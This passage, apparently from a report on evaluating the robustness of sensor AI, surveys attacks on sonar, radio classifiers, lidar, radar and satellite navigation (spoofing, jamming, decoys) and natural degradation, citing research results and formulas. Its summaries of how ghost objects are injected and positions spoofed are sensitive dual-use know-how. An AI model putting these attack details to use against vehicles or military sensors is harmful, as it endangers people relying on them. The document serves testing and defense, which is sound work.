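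The sea also changes the recording even when there is no attack. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) notes that accuracy can fall by ten points or more when the distance to the ship or the depth of the seabed changes. Defenses with a mathematical guarantee assume a limit on how far the input can change, and *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) concludes that the way sound travels underwater makes that assumption invalid.

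A better test would start from the sound itself. Simulators such as BELLHOP, which traces beams, and KRAKEN, which computes the sound field from its natural modes, calculate the sound that reaches a receiver for a chosen seabed, depth, distance and water temperature profile, which affects the speed of sound. As *UA-Bench* (2026) explains, real recordings mix the source with the effects of the water, whereas simulation lets a tester change one and hold the other fixed. *UA-Bench* uses BELLHOP to test recognition rather than attacks, but a tester could add an attacker's noise to the source, simulate its passage through a few hundred different sea conditions, and run the navy's own processing on each result.

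### Sonar that makes images

Imaging sonar sends out pulses and forms an image of the seabed from the echoes. A mine appears as a bright spot, with a dark shadow behind it where no sound reaches. An enemy can change the mine's shape, tilt it, partly bury it or cover it with sound-absorbing material.

The bright spot and the shadow depend on the same object. If the sonar is at height $H$ above a flat seabed and an object of height $h$ stands at horizontal distance $R$, the shadow has length

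$$\ell = \frac{hR}{H-h}.$$

With the sonar 10 meters above the seabed, a half-meter-tall mine 30 meters away casts a shadow of about 1.6 meters. A shadow half that long would mean the mine was only about 26 centimeters tall, and its bright spot in the image should change too. An image-attack library doesn't enforce this relationship, so it can shorten the shadow while leaving the mine unchanged.

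The published attacks on sonar images only partly account for the physics. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a survey, describes LASA, an attack on side-scan sonar images that accounts for how a rough surface reflects sound. Side-scan sonar looks out to both sides of a vehicle. The survey also describes adding noise to a detector's training data to make it more robust, which improved average precision by 8.9 percent.

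*ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks on a detector that finds harbor walls in sonar images. An underwater vehicle recorded the images in Portugal, some of them in a storm. The sonar repeatedly came out of the water, which left black lines of missing data in the images, and one attack imitates this fault by darkening only whole horizontal lines. Another may change every pixel, but only in proportion to its brightness, so dark areas stay dark. This is closer to how speckle behaves than a fixed cap is. The software searches for the smallest change that makes the detector miss a wall, and stops after two minutes if it finds none. Retraining the detector on the successful attacks improved its robustness by at most 1.85 percent.

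Aubard and colleagues call the lack of interest in attacks on sonar detectors surprising. Cost may be part of the reason. Blanford and Williams note in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* that training data are often limited and that collecting more at sea can be prohibitively expensive. Researchers therefore simulate data. *A Novel Context-Adaptive Fusion of Shadow and Highlight Regions* (2025) uses artificial images of mines with several kinds of underwater noise, which a test tool could adapt.

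The public evidence on sonar is limited to a handful of studies that alter stored charts or images. None of those described here played an attacking sound in the water or put an altered object on the seabed. Navies may well have done so in secret, but a vendor who says that a product covers sonar has no established public method for testing it.

### Radio signals

A radio receiver produces pairs of numbers, the in-phase value $I$ and the quadrature value $Q$. Engineers write each pair as one complex number, $x_n = I_n + iQ_n$, whose magnitude is the wave's strength at that moment and whose angle is its phase. A transmitter encodes data by varying the strength, the phase or both, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. In QPSK, a common scheme, each symbol has one of four phases, so the samples form four groups when plotted. A modulation classifier takes a short stretch of samples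 as input, perhaps 128 pairs, and predicts the scheme.

Emitter identification tries to recognize one particular transmitter. Even two radios of the same model differ slightly in the frequency of their oscillators and in how their amplifiers distort a strong signal. A machine-learning model can learn to tell the radios apart by these differences.

For radio, the natural perturbation budget is a ratio of powers. If $d_n$ is the change to sample $n$, the signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels is

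$$\mathrm{SPR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_n |x_n|^2}{\sum_n |d_n|^2}.$$

A perturbation with a tenth of the signal's amplitude has a hundredth of its power, so the signal-to-perturbation power ratio is 20 decibels. A higher ratio means a weaker attack. For comparison, changing every pixel of a mid-gray image by 8 steps out of 255 gives about 24 decibels. Dorje and colleagues use the inverse ratio, and their cap of one tenth of the scanner's power corresponds to 10 decibels on this scale.

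An image library would instead cap the change to each value separately. If a signal has an average power of 1 and the cap is 0.1 on both $I$ and $Q$, an attack that uses the whole cap has a power of 0.02, which is 17 decibels below the signal. If the transmitter moves away and its signal arrives with a tenth of the power, the same cap permits an attack only 7 decibels below the signal. The library would report both results under the same budget, although the second attack is ten times as strong relative to the signal. A library that expects brightness values from 0 to 255 may also set every negative number to zero, which destroys about half of a typical radio signal before the attack begins.

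Attacks on modulation classifiers are an established research subject. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) cites an early paper by Sadeghi and Larsson, along with papers on a black-box attack and a receiver designed to resist attacks. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and other standard methods, most of which were first developed for images. These methods add the perturbation directly to the signal, whereas an enemy outside the receiver has to transmit it over the air.

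The effect of the air depends on who transmits. If the sender alters their own signal, the message and the perturbation take the same path and arrive together, in the right relation to each other. A separate transmitter has a much harder task, because its signal arrives with an unknown phase. For a small perturbation aimed in the most damaging direction, an error of $\varphi$ in the phase changes the effect on the loss to roughly

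$$\Delta L(\varphi) \approx \Delta L(0)\cos\varphi.$$

A phase error of 60 degrees halves the perturbation's effect, 90 degrees eliminates it, and beyond that the perturbation helps the classifier. At 2 gigahertz the wavelength is 15 centimeters, so 2.5 centimeters of extra distance halves the effect.

Two separate radios also never run at exactly the same frequency. A difference of one part in a million at 2 gigahertz is 2,000 hertz. Over 128 samples, at a million samples a second, the phase drifts by about 92 degrees, so even an attack that starts perfectly aligned is out of alignment by the end of a single input. The attacker can search for a perturbation that works on average over many phases and delays, as in expectation over transformation, but will usually have to accept a weaker effect or use more power. Success rates from digital tests are therefore most realistic for a sender who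 disguises their own transmission.

That sender also needs someone on their own side to understand the message. If a QPSK signal arrives with ten times the power of the noise, an ordinary receiver gets about one bit in 1,300 wrong. Suppose the sender then adds a perturbation 10 decibels below the signal, which gives it the same power as the noise. If it disturbs the receiver as much as noise would, the error rate rises to about one bit in 80. Error-correcting codes can repair many of these mistakes, but they leave room for less data. A friendly receiver that knows the perturbation in advance could also subtract it. A report that a classifier failed 90 percent of the time is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the number of bits that got through.

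To fool emitter identification by imitating another radio, an attacker has to reproduce that radio's flaws using an amplifier that adds its own. If the attacker only wants to avoid recognition, adding some deliberate distortion or replacing a part may be enough. A digital attack bypasses the transmitter, so it can write a perfect copy of another radio's flaws into the file. The test should therefore pass each altered signal through a model of the attacker's transmitter, or preferably the actual transmitter, and then check whether the classifier still recognizes it. Recordings from several days would also help, since a radio's flaws can change with temperature.

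### What a test tool would need

One general "signals" module would probably not meet all these requirements because they differ too much. The table lists what a tool would need for each kind of model.

| Model | Data format | Physical constraint | Simulator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR classifier or detector | Complex image or raw echoes, with viewing angle | Reflectors or materials that fit on or near the object | Scattering model plus the radar's own image formation | Wrong labels or missed objects at each viewing angle, compared with random reflectors |
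| Range-profile classifier | Complex echo strength by distance | Echoes that some real arrangement of parts can produce | Three-dimensional scattering model | Wrong labels at each viewing angle |
| Passive sonar classifier | Original sound recording | Sounds a ship can add, or changes in its speed and machinery | BELLHOP or KRAKEN, then the navy's processing | Wrong ship types by distance and sea condition, on ships absent from training |
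| Imaging sonar detector | Echo data or image, with sonar height and distance | Shape, coating or burial, with matching bright spot and shadow | Sonar image simulator with realistic underwater noise | Missed objects, and false alarms per area searched |
| Modulation classifier | I and Q samples, with sampling rate | Power ratio at the receiver, with unknown phase and delay for a separate transmitter | Radio channel with noise, reflections and frequency error | Wrong labels, together with the friendly receiver's bit errors |
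| Emitter identification | I and Q samples at full bandwidth | Distortion that the attacker's own transmitter can produce | Transmitter model plus radio channel | Missed and false matches, over several days |

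## False signals fed to the sensor: spoofing, jamming and decoys

An enemy who bolts reflectors to a tank changes how radar records a real object. The enemy can also transmit signals directly to the sensor, or set out a decoy and hide the real object. The model may then interpret its input correctly and still mislead its user, so testers have to decide which part of the system they are checking for errors.

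### Where each attack acts

Jamming floods a sensor with energy so that it can't record the scene. Sensor spoofing sends the sensor a believable false signal, so that it records an object that isn't there or puts a real one in the wrong place. A decoy is a real object built to look like a different one. In an evasion attack, the recording still contains enough information for the right answer, but the model gets it wrong.

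Let $y$ be the truth about the scene, $x$ the recorded data, $f(x)$ the model's output, and $r(x)$ the answer that a competent analyst would give from the same data with unlimited time. The model errs when

$$f(x) \neq r(x),$$

and the data themselves mislead when

$$r(x) \neq y.$$

The earlier formula for evasion compared the model's output with the truth. That choice matters a great deal for spoofing, although it makes no difference for small pixel changes, because an analyst would still read the altered picture correctly.

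| Attack | Where it acts | What the sensor records | Does the model misread its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The scene | A real object that resembles another | Not if an analyst would be fooled too |
| Jamming | The sensor | Noise or glare instead of the scene | Not unless it finds an object in the noise |
| Spoofing | The sensor | A believable false measurement | Not if the false data are convincing |
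| Evasion | The scene, the sensor or the stored file | Data that an analyst would read correctly | Yes |

*A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) makes a similar distinction, with spoofing aimed mainly at the physical signal and adversarial attacks at the algorithm. But one attack can target both, as some of the following cases show.

### Hard cases

A camera model that labels an inflatable tank as a tank has made no error if an analyst would give the image the same label. The same decoy may look cold and hollow in a thermal image. If an analyst could tell from that image that the tank was fake, a model that still reported a tank would be wrong.

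Using a laser to turn a camera's image white is jamming. The model misses a truck in front of the camera because the truck doesn't appear in the image, and the harm comes from software that treats "nothing detected" as "nothing there". A weaker laser might only tint the image. If an analyst could still make out the truck but the model couldn't, that would be evasion.

Injecting false lidar points that trace a whole car is spoofing, and a detector that reports a car has classified them correctly. Some attacks inject only a few points, placed where they most affect the detector. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, describes this as a way around the difficulty of injecting many points. An analyst would see a few stray dots and no car, so this attack uses spoofing to achieve evasion.

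A false position fix can cause harm without changing the model's input. Suppose a drone's model draws a perfect box around a launcher, and other software converts the box into map coordinates using the drone's own position. If a spoofer has shifted that position by 10 meters, the coordinates will also be off by 10 meters, and a test of the model would not reveal the error.

Mirror attacks are harder to classify. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses flat mirrors to add objects to a lidar's data or remove them, and calls this spoofing. Under the definitions used here, it is closer to a decoy, because the mirror redirects the lidar's own pulses and nobody transmits a false signal. This affects the choice of defense, since a lidar that checks whether returning pulses are its own would presumably accept the ones from a mirror.

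### Lidar

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran the most realistic lidar test discussed here, on civilian vehicles. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), they aimed a roadside laser system at a lidar on a moving car from up to 110 meters away, to hide a pedestrian standing near the laser. At 60 kilometers an hour, the detector missed the pedestrian in 96 percent of cases when the car was 20 to 30 meters away, and in every case between 30 and 70 meters. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 meters, so the attack clearly caused the misses in that range. The car needs about 20 meters to brake from 60 kilometers an hour, not counting reaction time.

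Results for a newer lidar are harder to interpret. This lidar varies its pulses so that it can recognize its own, which the industry calls pulse fingerprinting, and the team used an adapted attack against it. At 60 kilometers an hour, the reported success rate was 100 percent beyond 40 meters but 50 percent between 20 and 30 meters. At that shorter distance, the detector missed the pedestrian 51 percent of the time even without an attack, so if a success simply means a miss, the attack added nothing there.

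The team also attacked a small self-driving test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable mock car without an attack, but drove into it at no more than 5 kilometers an hour under attack. In another run, it stopped for a ghost wall and stayed there until the attack ended. Autoware's detector in these runs used a fixed rule to group nearby points, not a learned model, so a tool that tests only machine-learning models could not have tested it.

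Vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to earlier ones. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked this process but assumed that the vehicle had no other sensor to help. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reported a success rate of nearly 100 percent against three positioning algorithms, using real recordings from a robot-like rig that also carried a motion sensor. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used radio interference instead of lasers, and found that it could make lidars malfunction even after strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility.

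### Automotive radar

A radar's echo travels out and back, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance, while a jammer's signal travels only one way and falls with the square. Doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its power but the jammer's signal only to a quarter. This makes jamming fairly easy, but *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that a blinded radar is also easy to notice. A ghost vehicle that moves plausibly is much harder to spot.

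Vennam and colleagues spoofed a vehicle-mounted commercial 24-gigahertz radar from up to 100 meters away. Their device reflects the radar's own signal back at a changed frequency, which alters the distance and speed the radar computes. Because the spoofed signal is a reflection, it also follows any pauses or random changes the radar makes to protect itself.

Timing is the main difficulty for an attacker who generates a new signal instead. If $c$ is the speed of light, a timing error $\Delta t$ moves the ghost by

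$$\Delta R = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2},$$

so an error of 20 nanoseconds moves it 3 meters. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, built a device that works out the radar's settings by listening to it. In their road tests, the ghost's distance was within 9.67 meters of the intended one in 90 percent of trials. Their simulation of a more capable device gave 1.09 meters.

*MadRadar* was also the first to make real objects disappear from this kind of radar. The radar reports an object only if its echo is stronger than the average of the neighboring measurements by a large enough factor. Suppose a car's echo is 50 times as strong as its surroundings and the required factor is 15. An attacker who makes the surroundings five times as strong reduces the car's factor to 10, so the radar no longer reports it. In one test, the attacker's device stood 15 meters from the radar while a car drove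 away from both. The radar lost the car as soon as the attack began, when the car was about 50 meters away.

Hunt and colleagues report that their attacks can succeed more than 95 percent of the time, based on simulations and physical experiments. However, their prototype was a software-controlled radio that ran at a much lower frequency than real car radars, and its processing chain contained no neural network. The Navy and the Air Force helped fund the work, and co-author Miroslav Pajic told Duke University that the lessons extend to cheap reconnaissance drones.

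### Cameras and satellite navigation

In their survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues list attacks that use lasers, infrared lamps and other strong lights to make cameras misread traffic lights or misjudge distances, but they give no success rates. They note that the attacker has trouble keeping the beam on target, and that nearby objects are harder to hide because they fill more of the image. An army trying to protect a vehicle from a distant drone would have the same aiming problem, but the vehicle would be easier to hide because it would take up few pixels in the drone's image.

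Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so they are vulnerable. In a carry-off attack, the false signal matches the real one, then slowly grows stronger until the receiver follows it. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) notes that a standard catalogue of attacks rates this one as highly unlikely because of the knowledge and equipment required. Yet the paper's test setup for a civilian car uses free software and a commercially available radio.

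Groups of drones might seem safer because each can compare its position with the others. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows why this can fail. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the true positions of two drones and the spoofer shifts both by the same amount $b$, then

$$(p_i + b) - (p_j + b) = p_i - p_j.$$

The distances between the drones still agree, so a check based on them finds nothing. In a simulation with eight drones, the position error was about 10.1 meters. Giving some of the drones an independent position reference reduced the others' error to 0.39 meters.

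*Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) attacked a smartphone that combined satellite signals with Wi-Fi, cellular and Bluetooth data. The attackers jammed the real satellite signals and then sent false ones from a laboratory signal generator. The phone reported a position near the false one, even though its network data indicated a different location.

All the physical tests in the table used civilian vehicles, phones or research equipment.

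| Work | Target | Attacker's equipment | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Lidar on a car at 60 km/h | Roadside laser that tracks the car | Up to 110 m | Pedestrian missed in 96–100% of cases at 20–70 m from the car |
| *D-SLAMSpoof* | Lidar positioning on a robot-like rig | Laser that tracks the lidar | Not stated | Nearly 100% on three algorithms |
| Hunt and colleagues | Experimental radar | Software-controlled radio | 15 m in stationary tests | Over 95%, partly from simulation |
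| Vennam and colleagues | Commercial radar on a vehicle | Device that modifies reflections | Up to 100 m | False distance and speed, no overall rate |
| *Guardian Positioning System* | Smartphone | Laboratory signal generator | Not stated | Reported position moved near the false one |
| *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* | Eight simulated drones | None (simulation) | Not applicable | About 10 m of error before correction |

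### Why combining sensors sometimes helps

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. A common method for positions weights each sensor's answer $p_i$ by its supposed accuracy. If $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of sensor $i$, the combined position is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i p_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose a phone trusts its satellite position to within 2 meters and its Wi-Fi position to within 20. The satellite position then gets 99 percent of the weight, and a spoofer who shifts it by 500 meters moves the combined position by about 495. Now suppose a vehicle combines the same satellite receiver with lidar positioning accurate to 10 centimeters. The 500-meter shift moves the result by only about 1.2 meters. (The numbers are invented, and a good system would also reject such a large disagreement outright.)

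This fits the smartphone result, where the attackers made their false signals look accurate so that those signals would dominate. It also fits the finding, cited in *SSD* (2025), that a constant false offset does much less harm to a system that combines satellite, motion and lidar data. The same paper warns of periods of vulnerability, which the formula may explain. When a lidar faces a featureless road, its expected error grows, so the satellite signal regains its influence. A patient attacker can also keep the false route consistent with the vehicle's real movements and the road map. This can evade the usual filters entirely, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026).

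Combining a camera and lidar to detect objects involves a trade-off between preventing attackers from hiding real objects and preventing them from creating false ones. If the system reports an object whenever either sensor detects one, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a truck but only one to create a false object. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false objects harder to create but real ones easier to hide.

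Many newer systems feed camera and lidar data into one neural network, which learns how to combine them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested such a model, BEVFusion, on recorded street scenes. They delayed the lidar data by one second but not the camera images. The model misplaced some objects and missed a vehicle only 10 meters ahead. Every measurement was genuine, but a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour moves 14 meters in a second, so the lidar data no longer matched the images. The experiment illustrates the problem with one scene and gives no failure rate. The delay was simulated, although the survey cites attacks that slowed detection by more than 8 seconds in some cases.

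There is little evidence on attacks against combined sensors. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or positioning in that survey had been tested against sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) and also found that most attacked a single sensor. They simulated a combined infrared and lidar attack that created convincing phantom objects, but didn't test it on a real vehicle. They excluded drones from their review because drones often have simpler sensors, so the results for cars may not apply to military drones.

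### What a product could replay

An attack-simulation product could be of some use here even without a transmitter. It could add a ghost car to recorded lidar data, delay one sensor or shift a stored position, then run the model on the result. It could also blank out the camera and check whether the system raises an alarm or reports an empty road. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and can show how much false data it takes to cause harm. Sato and colleagues found that their laser apparently had to remove at least 95 percent of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. A product could measure this threshold for another detector from recordings alone.

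It couldn't show whether the false signal would get through the receiver and its processing. If $q$ is the chance that the signal gets into the data as intended, and $m$ the chance that the system is misled once it does, the overall chance of harm is

$$P = q\,m.$$

A replay test estimates only $m$. Suppose it estimates $m$ at 95 percent. If the receiver blocks nearly everything and $q$ is 5 percent, the overall chance is about 5 percent, but if $q$ is 95 percent, it is about 90 percent. Sato and colleagues measured differences of this size on two lidars with pulse fingerprinting. An older laser attack removed at most about 20 percent of the points, while their adapted attack removed 96 to 100 percent. A product that deleted the points from a file would give the same result for both attacks.

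A recording also can't respond to what the vehicle does. If the vehicle brakes for a ghost, its sensor data should change from then on, but the recording continues as if the vehicle had driven on. A simulator can handle this, provided someone has checked it against real hardware. Hunt and colleagues checked theirs and found that it predicted the ghost's distance fairly well but underestimated the errors in its speed, because the simulation left out a flaw in the radio.

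### Electronic warfare or AI security?

One could argue that AI security vendors should leave spoofing, jamming and decoys entirely to military electronic warfare specialists, who already have transmitters, test ranges and permission to use them. If false data are identical to what a real car would produce, retraining cannot teach a model to distinguish the two using a single recording. The remedy is then to change the receiver, for instance by adding pulse fingerprinting, or to compare its data with another sensor's. The Autoware crash supports this view because no machine-learning model caused it.

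The harm often appears in the model's output, which is what the operator acts on. An electronic warfare team may report only that 30 false points got into the lidar data. Whether those points become a truck on the operator's screen depends on the model, and retraining may well help if an analyst would have dismissed them. The case for testing the model is stronger still with one like BEVFusion, because its neural network sets how much weight each sensor's data gets, and a radio engineer has no separate component to test for this.

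The reply seems right for these two kinds of attack but weak for a false position fix, which does not affect the detector. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) similarly counts cyber and electronic attacks only if they affect the AI components. A vendor could reasonably test only the model's response and leave the transmitting to the military. It would then need recordings from the military's jamming and spoofing trials, because false data the vendor invented might never get past the real receiver.

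## Degraded data and unfamiliar conditions

A sensor model can also fail when no enemy has tampered with the scene, the sensor or the data. Snow, a shaking camera, heavy video compression or an unfamiliar landscape may be enough. A tool that only searches for attacks can miss these cases of natural degradation.

### Three causes, three tests

Random corruption damages an input without regard to the model, as when rain streaks a lens or a weak radio link forces a drone to compress its video. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines a distribution shift as a difference between the data a model receives after deployment and the data it was trained on. Every image may be clean, but a model trained on images of tanks in summer fields might have to find tanks in a desert. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for the change that does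 the most damage.

Researchers usually group corruption and shift together as natural robustness, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), and contrast them with adversarial robustness. But a tester has to measure a different quantity for each of the three:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{corruption:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P,\; c\sim C_v}\big[L(f(c(x)),\,y)\big]\\
\text{shift:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),\,y)\big]\\
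\text{attack:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{d\in S} L(f(x+d),\,y)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

$P$ is the mix of scenes the model was trained on, $Q$ is the mix of scenes in the field, and $C_v$ is a family of random corruptions $c$ of severity $v$. Software can apply the corruptions to existing pictures, while an attack also needs a search algorithm. To measure a shift from $P$ to $Q$, the tester normally needs new pictures from the new location.

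Snow causes two of these problems at once, because falling flakes corrupt the image and white ground changes the background.

### Robust to one, fragile to another

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports how the same versions of ResNet50, a standard classifier of everyday photographs, performed under both corruption and attack. The table gives the percentage of images that each version labeled correctly.

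| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 39.2 | 18.1 |
| On attacked images | 60.5 | 29.1 | 58.5 |
| On random noise | 75.3 | 49.4 | 28.1 |

Training on attacked images more than tripled accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by ten points. A buyer who saw only the attack results would choose that version and get the worst of the three versions for bad weather. Most of that drop probably reflects a general loss of accuracy, since the standard and attack-trained versions both kept about half of their clean accuracy on corrupted images. The attack was also very weak, able to change each pixel by only about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with the common cap of 8 steps.

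Training on random noise helped with both problems. Accuracy on corrupted images rose partly because the test corruptions included noise, but it also rose on the other corruptions, from 42.3 to 47.1 percent.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports more favorable results for training on attacked images, finding that it helps against many corruptions. But both studies found that it does real harm in fog and low contrast, conditions that a drone's camera often meets.

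A larger comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), found no correlation between 61 detectors' resistance to attack and their resistance to corruption. This evidence is limited because the benchmark used each detector's worst score across all corruptions, and fog and motion blur pushed almost every detector's score close to zero. As its authors acknowledge, that left little variation to correlate with resistance to attack.

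*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that resistance to artificial corruption doesn't guarantee resistance to a real shift in the data either. The 2025 benchmark reports that, for segmentation, artificial corruptions are a good proxy for real adverse conditions. The two findings may be compatible, because artificial fog can plausibly stand in for real fog but not for a new type of vehicle.

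Training a model against attacks can make it less reliable when conditions change. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that this training can increase a model's reliance on misleading cues such as the background. If most tanks in the training pictures stand in mud, such a model may do worse when they stand in snow.

### Project Maven and an Air Force missile detector

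The best-known military figures concern Project Maven. Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time in various kinds of imagery, while Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. The comparison doesn't include soldiers' accuracy in snow, so part of Maven's drop may come from pictures that nobody could read well. The figures date from about 2024, and Maven's models have presumably improved since then.

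Human review catches only some of these errors. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images. Soldiers had to confirm the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. That step can catch false alarms but not tanks the program misses, because soldiers review only what it picks out.

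The Air Force case comes from a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was accurate about 25 percent of the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine carried the story in its December 2021 news roundup.

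Later accounts have blurred what the 90 and 25 percent figures measured. The 90 percent was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its developers' estimate of how well it worked. The 25 percent was its accuracy in a test Simpson described, though Military Times has since called it accuracy "in real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show how much the angle alone reduced accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data.

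About one in four of the answers the program gave with 90 percent confidence were right, when about nine in ten should have been. If the program had shown operators only the detections it rated above 80 percent, most of its errors could still have reached them.

### Newer evidence

Results varied similarly on footage from Ukraine. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested a general image-and-text model on 289 vehicle pictures cropped from three public videos. The model, which had no special training for the task, sorted vehicles by function, such as truck or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 and 88 percent of the time on two videos and 45 percent on the third, a result the team links to video quality. A model trained on military vehicles might do better, and three videos are a small sample.

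The same team has a larger set of 1,813 pictures from military trials in snowy Norway and rainy France, but ran the classifier only on the Ukrainian footage. The team mainly wanted to find out which conditions cause errors when nobody has listed them in advance. Its method groups test pictures by their surroundings and has a language model describe each group in a few words. The method worked fairly well on pictures of dogs, including those with added blur or snow. The descriptions overlapped for pictures of military vehicles, so the team doesn't yet recommend full automation.

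CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target recognition on Ukrainian drones works at up to 2 kilometers in optimal conditions but at 1 kilometer on average in combat. At half the distance, a vehicle covers four times as many pixels. The models also need a steady supply of new battlefield data, because the enemy keeps changing its methods of evasion.

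Civilian drones provide more detailed measurements. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on two sets of aerial pictures of people, under nine simulated conditions at three strengths. On one set, rain reduced the detectors' recall, the share of people they find, by at most 11 percent. Cutting the light to about 4.5 percent, which *AegisBench* compares to dim dusk, reduced recall to zero for all three detectors on both sets. In a test on 300 real drone images taken at night, 2 of 759 people were detected.

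Retraining on milder darkness recovered 6 to 19 points of recall at the darkest simulated level but did not help on the real night photos. A vendor who retrained a model this way and repeated the simulated test would see an improvement that would not carry over to the field.

The simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39 percent of people in the smoke and 6 percent in the dust. A tester therefore can't use one kind of haze to represent another. The operator also gets no warning of these failures, because a frame in which the detector has missed everyone looks like an empty one.

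*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that developers build and evaluate most anti-drone systems in clear air. Sensors can also fail before any model is involved. In *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence* (2026), Ukrainian drone crews told AFP that their cameras freeze in extreme cold.

### How a degradation test works

A degradation test begins with physical quantities that vary in the field, such as haze, blur, altitude or compression. The tester sets a realistic range for each one, makes copies of the test images at several levels, runs the model on all of them and plots its performance against the level. The detector's confidence threshold should stay at the value used for clean images, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani insist, because a drone crew can't readjust it every time conditions change.

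Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled their motion blur to the width of the frame, so the strongest blur was 100 pixels long in one set of pictures and 16 in the other. Most people in both sets were a similar size in pixels, so the same setting was much harsher in the first set. For military use, blur is better stated as a distance on the ground, which the tester can calculate from the drone's speed and the camera's exposure time.

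The tester also needs enough levels of degradation to see how performance changes as the data gets worse. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that recent detectors decline steadily as corruption increases in everyday photographs. But *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) found uneven responses that differed between ship detectors, and warns against setting sensor requirements on the assumption of a smooth decline. That study didn't test whether its smaller differences were statistically significant.

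### Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is free, open-source software for such tests. Its maker is Kitware, an American company that also has a contract in DARPA's SABER program. Kitware's *Welcome to NRTK's documentation!* (2026) credits the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office with funding the work.

NRTK can change the scene before the camera records it, imitate the camera itself, or add later damage such as compression, as Kitware's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* explains. This covers more of the sensing chain than a pixel attack does. The camera model comes from pyBSM, a library that calculates how light travels to a sensor and what the sensor makes of it. The user enters values such as the width of the aperture, the focal length, the spacing of the pixels and the distance to the target. For a camera pointing straight down, the width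 of ground that one pixel covers is

$$g = \frac{pR}{F},$$

where $p$ is the pixel spacing, $R$ the distance and $F$ the focal length. With pixels 8 micrometers apart and a 40-centimeter focal length, each pixel covers 4 centimeters at 2 kilometers and 8 at 4 kilometers.

Kitware's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* adds two kinds of electronic noise. Dark current comes from heat in the sensor, and read noise comes from the amplifiers. If a pixel collects $N$ electrons from light and $B$ from dark current, and the read noise is $r$ electrons, the standard signal-to-noise ratio is

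$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + B + r^2}}.$$

With invented daylight values of $N = 10{,}000$, $B = 100$ and $r = 25$, the ratio is about 97. If the light falls to 4.5 percent, as in the dusk test above, $N$ drops to 450 and the ratio to about 13. Darkening the finished daylight photograph with an image editor would leave the ratio near 97, because it would scale down the noise along with the signal. The result would be much less noisy than a real dusk photograph.

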